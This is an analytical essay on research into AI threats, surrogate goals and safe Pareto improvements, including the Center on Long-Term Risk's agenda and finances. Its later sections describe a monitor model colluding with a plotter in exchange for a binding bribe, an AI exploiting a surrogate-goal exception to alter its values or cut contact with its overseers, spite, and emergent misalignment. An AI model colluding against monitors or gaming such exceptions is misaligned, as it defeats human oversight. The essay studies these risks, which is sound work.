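Calling a scenario speculative can mean that too many things have to happen for it to come true. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that several powerful AIs coexist, a 50% chance that one of them has values worth threatening, a 20% chance that another then makes a serious threat, a 20% chance that it carries the threat out, and a 10% chance that the harm is astronomical. The chance that all five happen is one in 1,000.

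None of these assumptions is outlandish, but the result is small and very sensitive to them. Doubling every figure gives 3.2%, while halving every figure gives about 0.003%, a roughly thousandfold difference, and honest people could easily disagree that much.

Baumann replies that s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways, some of which nobody has thought of, so their total probability may be significant even if each particular story is unlikely. This is a reasonable defence of worrying about s-risks in general, but it is a weaker argument for surrogate goals, which help only if someone makes a threat. They wouldn't stop a sadistic dictator or an economy that runs on suffering digital workers. Threats could come to be carried out in several ways, including through extortion by people who use AI as a tool, but advocates of threat-resistance work can't count the probability of every s-risk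 in its favour.

The steps in a chain may also be more likely than they sound. One such step is that someone builds an AI to carry out a threat even after the threat has failed. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses something close to this as a way to keep the peace. The US and China might each give authority to AIs programmed to retaliate if the other side breaks an agreement to share resources, even once retaliation has become pointless. The essay compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation. If well-meaning people might want such systems, that step deserves a higher probability than it would if only extortionists wanted them.

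### Preparing without evidence

Another objection is that nobody has experience with threats between superintelligent AIs, so researchers may spend years improving an idea without discovering that it rests on a mistake. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics of work on extreme AI risks go further, arguing that speculative scenarios distract from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and privacy violations.

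AI developers who accept the need to prepare for extreme risks still have to decide how far ahead to look. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers must prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. They propose that Google DeepMind prioritise risks where it can foresee how those capabilities might arise, and defer "even more speculative risks" to future research.

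The plan focuses on AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. It also excludes what it calls *structural risks*, which arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AIs when no single one is at fault. Two well-behaved AIs that lock in incompatible demands would fit this description. The plan does cover misalignment, such as an AI that blackmails people against its developer's wishes, and misuse, such as a criminal using an AI for extortion.

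This line separates small threats from astronomical ones. Current models can already negotiate and give instructions to other agents, so it is easy to foresee how one might make or face a commercial threat. Nobody can say in similar detail how an AI would come to hold a galaxy's population hostage. On DeepMind's approach, it would therefore make sense to study now how models respond to ordinary threats and leave the theory of astronomical threats for later.

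DeepMind's reasons for excluding structural risks don't all apply to threat-resistance work. Shah and colleagues say these risks often need a custom-made approach and new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily provide. But a developer could put a surrogate goal in its own model without waiting for a treaty.

The plan also assumes that AI capabilities will grow without sudden large jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them. If so, small threats should appear before catastrophic ones and show researchers what they got wrong. This is a good reason to defer some questions, but Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that AI will automate research and speed up progress so much that people have very little time to react. In that case, useful evidence could arrive only shortly before researchers needed to act on it.

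### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the stakes are large enough, almost any probability can seem to justify action. The forum writer who made the wild guess also estimates that work on s-risks is 10¹² times as valuable as other work on existential risk, before taking probabilities into account. By that estimate, s-risks could be a billion times less likely than extinction and still be 1,000 times as important, so evidence about AI would hardly affect the conclusion. Most people would take this as a sign of an error in the calculation, even if they couldn't identify it.

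Advocates usually reply that the probability isn't tiny. Baumann argues that dismissing s-risks requires high confidence that their probability is negligible, and that such confidence is hard to justify. This puts rather too much of the burden of proof on skeptics. It is also hard to justify confidence that the probability is *above* one in a million, and the lack of a disproof isn't enough reason to assign scarce researchers to the problem.

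A better reply distinguishes the size of the risk from one person's effect on it. A single researcher may have only a one in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, but this is also true of much ordinary work on large problems. If the risk is one in 1,000 and a field of 100 researchers could remove a tenth of it, each researcher would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a million on average. People accept odds like these when they vote or inspect aircraft. The objection about tiny probabilities is strong only if the whole risk is tiny, and the estimates needed to judge that are missing.

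Vast stakes also increase the harm an intervention could do if it backfires. An intervention with a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe might have a similar chance of causing one. DiGiovanni discusses this under the name *cluelessness*, the worry that it is too hard to tell which present actions will reduce suffering in the distant future. The size of the stakes doesn't help someone decide whether to intervene if they are unsure whether the expected effect is good or bad.

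### Planning for AIs that don't exist yet

DiGiovanni responds to cluelessness by looking for decisions in the near future that could push the world into a lasting state, such as releasing an AI that can protect its own goals from change. If some of these states are more prone to s-risks than others, researchers need to predict events only up to that point, not over the millions of years that follow. DiGiovanni admits that it may still be very hard to tell which states are dangerous, or to stop the world from drifting into them.

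Researchers may not need to know much about future designs. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't depend on predicting how future AIs would bargain, although unfamiliar designs might break its other assumptions, such as the ability to verify commitments. Future AIs are also likely to descend from some form of today's language models. If they do, researchers can study how training shapes bargaining instead of reasoning about a perfectly rational superintelligence. This argument has become stronger as language models have improved, but a change in how AIs are built could still make much of the work obsolete.

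Waiting for uncertainty to clear up can also make peaceful agreements harder to reach. Forethought imagines that the US and China each have an even chance of winning a race for 10,000 units of resources, and that the loser will get 1 unit. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, each would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer an equal split of 5,000 each. But they can make this deal only while neither knows who will win, because a likely winner would have little reason to share. Forethought also warns that early deals could be rash and hard to reverse, which is the kind of unwise commitment that researchers who study threats are trying to prevent.

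### Wars between AIs with alien values

Some sceptics argue that most conflicts between AIs wouldn't matter morally, even if they were frequent and destructive. Suppose a misaligned AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and a rival threatens to melt them down. People don't care much about paperclips, so they have no particular reason to mind if the rival carries out the threat. More generally, if an AI's goals have nothing to do with what people value, the opposite of those goals should be neutral too.

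This seems right for the AIs it describes. DiGiovanni likewise expects most possible goals to be indifferent to suffering. Anyone estimating the harm from executed threats should therefore leave out most wars in which both sides have such goals, even very large ones.

The main worry is conflicts in which at least one side has values close to ours. A paperclip maximiser could threaten to hurt people to get its way with an AI that cares about them. Suppose two powerful AIs each have the same independent chance of sharing human values. If that chance is 10% or 90%, there is an 18% probability that exactly one of them does. If it is 50%, the probability is 50%. On this simple model, partial success at alignment creates the most opportunities for this kind of threat.

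Complete success at alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because human values also conflict. In Forethought's example, Alice and Bob are humans who disagree about animals. An AI that faithfully served Alice might make the same threat on her behalf.

Misaligned AIs may also have values closer to ours than a paperclip maximiser's. DiGiovanni notes that an AI trained on human data could learn to want revenge, and that one meant to care about happiness might acquire a badly distorted idea of it. Acting against a distorted human value could harm people. For example, if an AI wanted vast numbers of living people but didn't care whether they were happy, its enemies would have a reason to threaten lives.

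Finally, a war can cause suffering that neither side intends. Baumann suggests that an AI might run detailed simulations of people to predict what they would do in a conflict, and that the simulated people might be sentient. Two AIs indifferent to human welfare could do this on a huge scale. A surrogate goal would not help the simulated people, because nobody would be using their suffering as a threat, but an SPI that kept the AIs from fighting might help them.

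## Whether the work can be left to aligned successors

Even if threats put a great deal at risk, an aligned successor might solve the problem faster and better than people can. Researchers who would otherwise work on threats might then do more good by making sure the successor is aligned.

### The argument for waiting

A superintelligent AI with something important to lose would have strong reasons to bargain well, and it would be better at working out how than the people who write bargaining theory for it. It would probably find any good solution that they could find.

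Deferral doesn't depend on superintelligence, though. AI assistants that were only as good as today's researchers would still work much faster, and a company could run thousands of copies. They would also have information that people now have to guess at, such as what the first powerful AIs are like and how well those AIs can verify one another's commitments.

We may also never get an aligned successor. A misaligned AI might ignore human research on bargaining or use it for its own ends. That research then seems wasted either way, because an aligned AI doesn't need it and a misaligned AI won't use it for our benefit. On this view, alignment is the better investment because it affects which kind of AI we get.

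Aligned AIs could also help before anyone solves the bargaining problem. An honest AI adviser would warn a government's leaders if their negotiating strategy was likely to get them killed. Only a handful of governments could start or stop a conflict on that scale, and so far they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They may not need a theory of SPIs if they are warned in time.

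Well-known alignment researchers have expressed similar views without applying them to threats. In the 2021 question session, Christiano said that technical work on problems such as rash binding commitments would often be "a bit rougher than alignment", because it would mean researching how to use AI to reduce them. He also said that if alignment seemed less of a risk, the next thing to work on would be the pressures that change people's collective values in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This puts alignment first, but it isn't an argument that bargaining research can wait.

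In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, compares AI-driven alignment research to hiring. Managers get more done by hiring people, including people more competent than they are. The risks include hiring someone whose work looks good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it, and Shah thinks such risks are more severe with AIs. He also thinks it would be misleading to describe the whole plan as getting others to do the work. Shah was writing about alignment research, but the comparison also applies to bargaining research, since people who delegate it still need to know enough to judge the results.

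### Why general ability may not be enough

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni questions whether smarter AIs will automatically bargain better. More capable AIs should be good at reaching an outcome that everyone wants, but when each side wants a different outcome, how well a bargaining method works depends on who the other parties are.

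An AI that has mostly dealt with opponents who give in learns to make high demands, and it is right to do so in the environment it knows. When two such AIs meet, they clash, even though neither is bad at learning. A very capable AI might realise that its past opponents were unusual and allow for this, but it would still have to guess what the new opponent had learned.

An AI could also become powerful before it becomes good at bargaining. It might excel at engineering or persuasion, gain a lot of authority, and only then face its first serious dispute with an equal. This argument applies more strongly to the first powerful AIs than to a mature superintelligence.

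### What alignment would have to guarantee

In its 2022 series of posts, the Center on Long-Term Risk set out conditions under which technical work on conflict between AGIs would make a difference. First, AGIs must be at some risk of conflict, either because they might fail to avoid conflicts that harm them or because they might not mind conflicts that harm us. Second, intent alignment must be either insufficient to prevent the conflict or unnecessary for reducing it. If it were both sufficient and necessary, people who worry about conflict should work on alignment instead.

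Human research can be useful if aligned AIs would sometimes blunder into conflict, or if people could make misaligned AIs less destructive. Either condition would rebut the argument that this research is wasted whether or not AI is aligned.

Intent alignment could be insufficient because an AI can try to do what people want and fail. The posts focus on *unendorsed conflict*, meaning conflict that the AI's human principal wouldn't have endorsed on reflection at the time of deployment. The term excludes wars that the principal really wants, which are mainly a problem of restraining people, but includes wars that the principal supports only after somebody has manipulated them.

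An intent-aligned AI would start a conflict its principal doesn't endorse only if it bargained badly or misunderstood the principal's wishes, and consulting the principal failed to prevent the mistake. The AI might misjudge how bad the principal would find a particular war, or how the principal would want to think about a difficult bargaining problem. The second is harder to ask about because most people have never considered the question.

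Needing two failures is less reassuring if a sudden crisis could cause both. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. Suppose instead that one dispute in ten is a crisis, and that each failure has a 70% chance of happening in a crisis and a 3% chance otherwise. Each failure still happens about 10% of the time, but both happen together about 5% of the time.

### When consulting people fails

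An aligned AI should check with its overseers before doing anything as drastic as starting a war. But its overseers may be dead or out of reach, or an attack may leave no time to ask them. They may also have given up control so that the AI could act faster. For example, a company's board might begin by reviewing every major decision of an AI chief executive, then stop because its competitors' AIs act faster. This could happen even if every board would prefer that they all kept the reviews, because no board wants to be the only one still doing them.

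Propaganda or a persuasive AI may have corrupted the overseers' values, leading them to approve a conflict they would once have rejected. They may also wrongly assume that an AI brilliant at science can be trusted to bargain alone.

Overseers might even give up control on purpose. Opponents can pressure a leader who is able to call off an attack. If the leader gives the decision to an AI and removes any way to overrule it, opponents have nobody left to pressure, as when a driver in a game of Chicken throws the steering wheel out of the car. Finally, developers may have locked in a bad design, so that people consulted later can no longer change how the AI bargains.

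Only some of these cases support doing research now. If the main danger is that overseers will be absent or too slow, an aligned successor could help them write good instructions beforehand, during a calm period. The case for early work is stronger when people lock in a design or give up control before they have a successor that could advise them against it.

### Two kinds of lock-out

DiGiovanni distinguishes between implementation lock-out, which leaves an AI unable to use an SPI, and incentive lock-out, which leaves it able to use one but removes somebody's reason to agree to it.

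Implementation lock-out could occur, for example, if developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, in order to prevent misalignment. If a war between AIs then wipes out humanity, the surviving AI can't adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception that would allow a surrogate goal when the AI can't consult humans. This leaves open whether developers could make the exception without weakening their oversight.

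This example shows that a sensible rule can cause unintended harm, but the danger seems fairly easy to avoid. An AI that saw the war coming could ask for permission while there were still people to ask. The rule also allows some other SPIs. For instance, the AI could agree to honour the result of a simulated war without changing its values. Developers would do more damage by giving an AI an irrevocable order to enforce its demands regardless of any later agreement.

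Incentive lock-out is harder to see. DiGiovanni's 2023 post describes an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned AI called Clippy. They could try a procedure proposed by Yudkowsky, in which each starts with the deal it considers fair and then offers a series of compromises. Each further offer might leave the AI that makes it 2 units worse off and the other AI 1 unit worse off. They should eventually reach a deal that wastes some value but is much better than fighting, and neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

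Clippy may still refuse to take part, fearing that Friendly will demand more once Friendly knows they will avoid the worst kind of conflict. Friendly can promise not to, but Clippy then needs evidence of what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused. Many things may have influenced Friendly's demands by then, and Clippy may be unable to tell whether the prospect of the procedure was one of them.

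Greater intelligence might not solve this problem, because a successor that works out what evidence its developers should have kept can't go back and keep it. If others will only trust an AI whose developers made their decisions in a particular order, the developers need to know this before they make those decisions. If a surrogate goal works only when it is adopted before all other bargaining commitments, a single earlier commitment could make it useless.

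The order may not matter this much. Researchers still disagree about what an AI must prove before others will join an SPI, and some proposed conditions would be much easier to meet than others. The urgency is therefore uncertain, which is a good reason to do enough research to find out which early decisions are dangerous, but a weaker reason to work out the whole theory now.

If AIs will probably use SPIs without help, as DiGiovanni concedes, that also limits what the research can achieve. Suppose they would do so in 90% of the conflicts where SPIs could help. Research could then make a difference in at most the remaining 10%. If it fixed a fifth of those cases, it would help in 2% of all the conflicts. That could still be very valuable if the conflicts were catastrophic, but the research would prevent much less harm than SPIs can prevent in total.

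The most practical part of the plan is to collect scenarios in which lock-out happens and turn them into a checklist for developers and AIs. DiGiovanni would drop the checklist if most of the risk came from commitment races in general, which are hard to prevent with simple rules. The checklist might also be unnecessary if AIs and people avoid these mistakes once they have heard of SPIs. In that case, putting good explanations of SPIs in AI training data might be enough.

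### How well AIs do this kind of research

The argument for deferral relies on the prediction that AIs will become good at bargaining theory before they make serious bargaining mistakes. In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. They do help with some conceptual tasks, and DiGiovanni thinks that number may soon grow quickly. This assessment is informal and comes from a group with an interest in the answer, and developers have released stronger models since April.

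People could still delegate other parts of the work to AIs that are weak at conceptual reasoning. If researchers have a good test of whether a model makes commitments that rule out SPIs, AI agents may be able to find training methods that improve the model's score. The agents are less likely to know whether the test measures the right thing, so a human researcher could accomplish more by designing a good test than by spending the same time looking for a training method.

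Proofs are another promising kind of work to delegate, because AIs can prove difficult theorems and computers can check many of the proofs. But a correct theorem about the wrong model of bargaining could do harm if people relied on it, so somebody still has to decide whether real AIs resemble the agents in the theorem.

DiGiovanni expects two main obstacles to delegating SPI research. People may be unable to tell which tasks AIs do reliably, because conceptual work is hard to check quickly. AIs may also lack data and tools specific to the subject. CLR is therefore developing a benchmark that includes tasks such as noticing when a writer confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", and separating important objections from ones that only sound plausible. Another task is to reproduce results that CLR hasn't published, which a model can't have memorised.

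The benchmark should show which tasks an AI can do alone and at which steps it should check with people. CLR plans to keep it private for now, partly because an AI company that trained on it might improve its models' conceptual reasoning in general, which could be dangerous as well as useful. CLR also wants to collect examples from its own work with AI assistants, especially arguments that look convincing but contain subtle mistakes.

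Sabotage by a misaligned assistant worries DiGiovanni less here than it might in alignment research. An SPI benefits all sides, so a misaligned AI has no clear reason to prevent people from discovering one. This also supports deferral, since it suggests people could get useful help from an AI they didn't fully trust. They would still need to be careful about which SPI it recommended, because some would give the AI a larger share of the gains than others.

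### Whether short timelines make the work more urgent

If powerful AI is coming soon, people have less time both to prevent early mistakes and to make progress before AIs take over the research. These effects have opposite implications for whether to leave the work to AIs, so an example is useful.

Suppose a question would take a team of people four years to answer, and that in two years AI assistants will do the same work 20 times as fast. The assistants could answer the whole question in about ten weeks. If the team starts now, it will be halfway through when the assistants arrive and will save them about five weeks of work. If the assistants arrive in one year instead, starting now will save them only about two and a half weeks. For ordinary research, shorter timelines therefore make early work less valuable.

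Even if AI assistants can finish the research in time, people may not have time to check the answer. Suppose developers will make their first important commitments six months after the assistants arrive. If the research takes ten weeks and people then need six months to understand and evaluate it, they will miss the deadline. Early work that halved the evaluation time would let them finish about three weeks before the deadline. This could be more useful than partly answering the question in advance.

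Early work matters even more if developers make those commitments before the assistants arrive, because later research can't help unless the commitments are reversible. The order of events matters more than the date. Short timelines are a reason to defer questions that can wait until good assistants arrive, and to work now on decisions that developers will make before then.

Longer timelines don't automatically strengthen the case for starting now. They leave more time to develop the theory, but later researchers can use that time too. Those researchers will know more about how AIs work and can avoid studying designs that nobody ends up using.

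### If no aligned successor arrives

Some interventions could reduce the harm from conflict even if alignment fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in its posts that broad changes to an AI's preferences are more likely to survive misalignment than detailed rules about how it should bargain. Its main example of a broad change is avoiding spite.

Suppose that two AIs train together, and that *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their rewards. A training process selects for spite if it favours an AI that acts as though it wants to maximise

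*r*₁ − *c* × *r*₂,

where *c* is greater than zero and measures how much it is willing to give up to harm the other. If training goes wrong, the AI may come to care about something other than its reward, such as a rough substitute *f*₁. But it may then still want to reduce *f*₂, the corresponding substitute for the other AI. Developers can therefore predict that it will be spiteful without knowing exactly what it will want.

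This can happen when developers compare AIs with each other. Suppose two AIs would each score 10, but one can give up 1 point to take 5 from the other. It then scores 9 and its rival scores 5. If the developers keep whichever AI has the higher score, they will select the saboteur. If they instead judge each AI by its own score, sabotage only lowers the saboteur's result.

The posts illustrate this with two AI systems that guard vaults and report to human overseers. If the overseers repeatedly select whichever system gets more reward, they encourage the systems to undermine each other. They can remove this incentive by not making the systems compete, even if they don't know how to make either one tell the truth.

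Human evolution offers a partial precedent. An outside observer might not have predicted that people would care about music or religion, but could have predicted from how people competed and cooperated that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another. Altruism and spite still affect human conflicts, although evolution shaped them over far longer than any AI training run.

Developers may have to act early. Once an AI understands its training, it may behave well only because it knows its overseers reward this. Rewarding cooperation would then teach it little except how to look cooperative. Simple rewards for kindness and penalties for cruelty might work better before the AI reaches this stage. They could also matter for an AI that trains alone, because it may still encounter fictional or simulated agents.

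A detailed bargaining rule seems less likely to survive than an absence of spite. Suppose developers train an AI to concede to surrogate threats exactly as often as to real ones. If the AI secretly has other goals, it may follow the rule only until it is powerful enough to stop. An AI without spite doesn't need to remember or obey any rule, because it has no desire to hurt others as an end in itself.

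However, an AI could retain knowledge about SPIs even if it doesn't retain a rule. A misaligned AI might use an SPI because it, too, wants to avoid the losses of war. If its training data included a clear explanation of how to use one, human research could help even if the AI had no interest in obeying people. This weakens the claim that bargaining theory is useless without alignment, although an AI capable enough to use the theory might discover it alone.

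There are good reasons not to expect too much from reducing spite. An AI might be spiteful only towards its training partner, in which case removing the competition would achieve little. A general habit of harming others is more likely if the AI trains in several environments that reward spite, because one such habit is simpler to learn than a separate grudge against each opponent. An AI without spite could still threaten people to get resources. The posts acknowledge that steering a misaligned AI's behaviour in any particular direction seems difficult.

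### What to do now and what to leave for later

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that aligned assistants may be able to do much of this research. It concludes that people should give less priority to questions they can probably defer and more to working out how to use the assistants well. It proposes, for example, a manual for the overseers of aligned AGIs, which might include advice to stop their AIs from reasoning at all about some subjects, such as distant superintelligences, if that reasoning could lead to bad commitments.

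The questions and tasks can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Question or task | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules or commitments would prevent later use of SPIs? | Now | Developers may adopt them before AIs can give good advice |
| Must a surrogate goal come before other commitments? | Now | A mistake in the order may be permanent |
| Which kinds of training encourage spite? | Now | Later training may only teach an AI to hide it |
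| What should an AI do in a dispute if it can't consult anyone? | Now, in simple form | The first AI to face this may not reason well about it |
| Building tests and collecting subtly flawed arguments | Now, to prepare for delegation | People need to be able to judge the assistants' work |
| Writing a list of well-defined open questions | Shortly before delegation | It has little value until assistants can answer them |
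| Proving more theorems about idealised agents | Later | AIs can do this quickly, and others can check the proofs |
| Choosing the best SPI for a particular dispute | Later | The answer depends on who is bargaining and over what |

It is unclear whether the study of AIs' views on decision theory can be left to successors. These views may affect whether an AI wants to use SPIs, and DiGiovanni would leave the study of this to future AI assistants because it seems less urgent or harder to make progress on. But DiGiovanni also notes that such views don't correct themselves, so later AIs may inherit them from earlier AIs or from people. The assistants may then already hold the views that should have been questioned, and see no reason to question them. Developers could lower this risk without settling the philosophical questions by telling AIs to be cautious about irreversible decisions that depend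 on those questions and to consult people whenever they can.

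## Side effects, competing uses of resources and present spending

Some threat-resistance work may be too urgent to leave to aligned successors but still a poor use of the people available, because it could make something else worse or because they could do more good elsewhere. One reader of DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda complained that too few researchers work on the conceptual side of alignment to follow up every interesting idea, and wished CLR would work on something more clearly likely to matter. DiGiovanni replied that the agenda is for readers who already share CLR's general priorities. It therefore argues for SPIs to people who worry about conflict between AIs, and doesn't try to show that such conflict deserves researchers more than alignment does.

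### Cooperation at other people's expense

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves the agents doing the bargaining at least as well off, but it can harm everyone else. Suppose two misaligned AIs both want control of a country's power grid. A real fight might cripple them both and give people a chance to take the grid back. If the AIs simulate the fight instead, both avoid the damage, but the winner takes over at full strength and people lose that chance.

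Better tools for making promises could have the same effect. Some plans for overseeing AI use one model to monitor another. Suppose the monitor gets a reward worth 10 for reporting a plot, and the plotter offers it a reward worth 30 for staying silent, to be delivered once the plot succeeds. The monitor has little reason to trust an ordinary promise, because the plotter won't need its help by then. But if the plotter can bind itself to keep the promise, silence has a higher expected value than reporting whenever the monitor's estimate of the plot's chance of success is above one in three.

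CLR's 2022 posts on conflict between AGIs acknowledge that cooperative AIs might collude against people, but leave analysis of that risk to others. DiGiovanni wants cooperative uses of commitment to advance faster than aggressive ones. That is a sensible precaution against war, but it doesn't guard against collusion, because collusion is a form of cooperation.

A comparison with contract law in Clifton's 2020 agenda suggests a more useful safeguard. Enforceable contracts have helped people trade and cooperate, but the law doesn't typically let people commit to a threat by agreeing to be jailed if they don't carry it out. Whoever runs the platforms on which AIs make binding agreements could likewise refuse to enforce some of them, such as agreements to hide something from an overseer. This would work only while the AIs had no other way to bind themselves.

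The danger of collusion is a stronger reason against general research on commitment and mutual inspection than against research on SPIs. For commercial reasons, AIs will probably get better at making binding agreements whatever CLR does. A paper about how to use those agreements to avoid a war adds little to that ability.

### Changing a model's goals and training

DiGiovanni expects little risk of misalignment from an exception that lets an AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't ask humans for approval. That may be too optimistic, because the AI itself would judge whether the exception applied. A flat ban is easier to police, since any unapproved change breaks it. Under the exception, an AI that wanted different values could describe them as a surrogate goal, or let its connection to its overseers fail so that it couldn't ask. The danger comes from AIs that follow rules but look for loopholes,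 since a thoroughly misaligned AI would ignore the ban anyway and a well-aligned one wouldn't abuse the exception. Developers could avoid most of this danger by approving a particular surrogate goal beforehand. They could also leave the AI's values alone and train it only to respond to surrogate threats as though it minded them.

Training can also change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In a *Nature* paper listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively or claimed that AI should enslave humans, and as many as half of their responses were misaligned. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In another experiment on the same page, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after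 training on data that expressed unpopular but harmless tastes in things like music and architecture.

The second result is a little worrying for surrogate goals, because a strong aversion to burning money is also an odd preference. Oesterheld and colleagues measured mild side effects when they trained a model to have a surrogate goal, but a developer should still test for emergent misalignment before putting one into a widely used model. Training a model to be wary of commitments carries a different risk, which is that the model might put off useful commitments, including a commitment to use an SPI.

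DiGiovanni focuses on clear-cut failures partly as a precaution against such side effects, and intends to think further about them as CLR decides how AI companies should use the results. These precautions are adequate for small experiments, but they would offer much less protection if a company trained its main model on CLR's data and nobody checked what else had changed.

CLR is keeping its benchmark of conceptual reasoning private for now to avoid speeding up general capabilities. The drawback is that companies can't train on it, and DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* that lock-out is more likely if AIs aren't especially good at reasoning about SPIs. Neither effect seems large, because companies already have strong reasons to improve their models' reasoning and a specialised test from a small charity would add little.

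The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has also studied when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them, and reports progress in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). In a related programme, "strategic readiness", CLR is working out under what conditions it could safely act on its research and which events would show that it was time to do so. Much of this work isn't public, so outsiders have to take its quality partly on trust.

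### Who does the work now

CLR is a small charity. The table combines income and spending from the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* with employee numbers from Open Charities' *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*.

| Period ending December | Income | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million | 15 |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million | 13 |
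| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million | 17 |

The 2024 spending included three grants to outside researchers, worth £128,874 in total. One of the example grants in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) covered living expenses for an independent project on SPIs. In its *2025 Budget*, the charity planned to spend £1.50 million, including £880,000 for employees. That total is about a third less than it spent in 2024, excluding grants.

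In November 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed nine staff on its *Team* page, six of them researchers. Four of the researchers do empirical work and two do conceptual work, including DiGiovanni, who leads the SPI agenda. CLR also had four research affiliates and, over the summer, eight research fellows.

The 2025 budget lists costs by type, not by research topic, so it doesn't show how much went to work on threats. If SPIs take up the time of one or two of the six researchers, and each researcher accounts for an equal share of CLR's costs, SPI work would cost roughly £250,000 to £500,000 a year under that budget. Some of the research also happens at universities. Oesterheld, for example, is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and helps run a lab there on the foundations of cooperative AI.

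As of October 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) names four institutional donors on its *Transparency* page: Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. None is an AI company. The Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI, supported CLR's work on spite in 2025.

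In December 2025 CLR asked donors for another $400,000 for 2026, about a fifth of its 2025 budget. It wanted to hire up to three empirical researchers, one researcher for strategic readiness and a community coordinator, and to pay for computing. None of these posts was for SPI theory, so donors couldn't assume that a gift to CLR would fund more of it.

Other research organisations ask for much more. Forethought sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), partly to study how to prevent people from using AI to seize power. The two requests cover different plans, so they only roughly indicate each organisation's size. Alignment as a whole also includes teams at the largest AI companies, in universities and in government institutes, and direct work on threats is almost certainly a tiny fraction of it.

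Small size makes it more likely that important questions remain open, but more money wouldn't necessarily answer them quickly. At the end of 2024, CLR had £2.52 million in unrestricted reserves, more than its budget for 2025. A shortage of people limited its tests of language models in 2026.

### How CLR's priorities have moved

CLR's broad 2020 agenda covered relations between states, governance, bargaining theory, machine learning, human overseers and the foundations of rational choice. Clifton also asked whether the world would be safer with one dominant AI or several. A single dominant actor would have no rivals to fight, but trying to create one might start an arms race and would be hard to reconcile with Forethought's work on preventing seizures of power.

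In 2024 most of CLR's research still concerned conflict between AIs, with a growing interest in language models. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposed identifying the properties that make an AI more likely to contribute to s-risks, finding ways to measure them, and applying the measurements to current models. This gave CLR research it could do before any AI is capable of making threats on a galactic scale.

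Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor became research director but left in August. That year CLR settled on two agendas, SPIs and malicious *personas*, which now cover most of its work. Personas are bundles of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour, and CLR is most worried about spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

CLR says it studies personas because a malicious AI would be an especially bad alignment failure for anyone concerned about suffering, and because personas help researchers reason about how training generalises. The work also attracted wide interest, including follow-up studies by OpenAI and Anthropic. CLR kept SPIs on its agenda because it considers them unusually robust, and it says others who have thought a lot about s-risks broadly agree.

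The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the main advocate of threat-resistance work, now describes its 2020 list of priority areas as outdated. By early December, it had listed 15 publications for 2026, nine on personas and six on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and bargaining. This is a crude measure, since a short post counts as much as a paper in *Nature*, but CLR appears to put most of its researchers and publications into work on personas, which is closer to ordinary alignment research. For 2027, CLR expects to continue with SPIs but wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed again.

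### Other ways to reduce suffering

Work on personas overlaps with threat-resistance work because a spiteful AI loses less by carrying out a threat. Persona work also addresses harm that surrogate goals can't prevent, such as cruelty by an AI that makes no demands. CLR has investigated whether a model trained on zero-sum games becomes spiteful in other settings, but hasn't published the results.

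Researchers can already reduce the unwanted traits a model learns in training by using *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction to the training data that asks for an unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Suppose every answer in the training data is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is gone. Because the instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, training puts less pressure on it to do so by default.

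CLR reports that Anthropic found the technique effective at preventing *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work, and the broader misalignment that can follow. Prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and the technique can also weaken traits that developers want to keep. But it works on today's models, and at least one AI company has tested it. Surrogate goals have no comparable record, which is a good reason for a suffering-focused funder to prefer the research on personas.

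Developers could also give AIs preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose two equally strong AIs dispute 100 units of a resource, and the winner of a fight would get everything. An AI that values each unit equally won't accept less than 50. An AI whose satisfaction grows with the square root of what it gets would accept 25. Its satisfaction from a fight would be either √100 = 10 or 0, which averages 5, the same as √25. Two AIs of the second kind could agree on any split between 25–75 and 75–25, which leaves much more room for compromise. Developers may want cautious AIs for other reasons, which would make this approach easier to promote. However, an AI willing to settle for 25 is easier to exploit.

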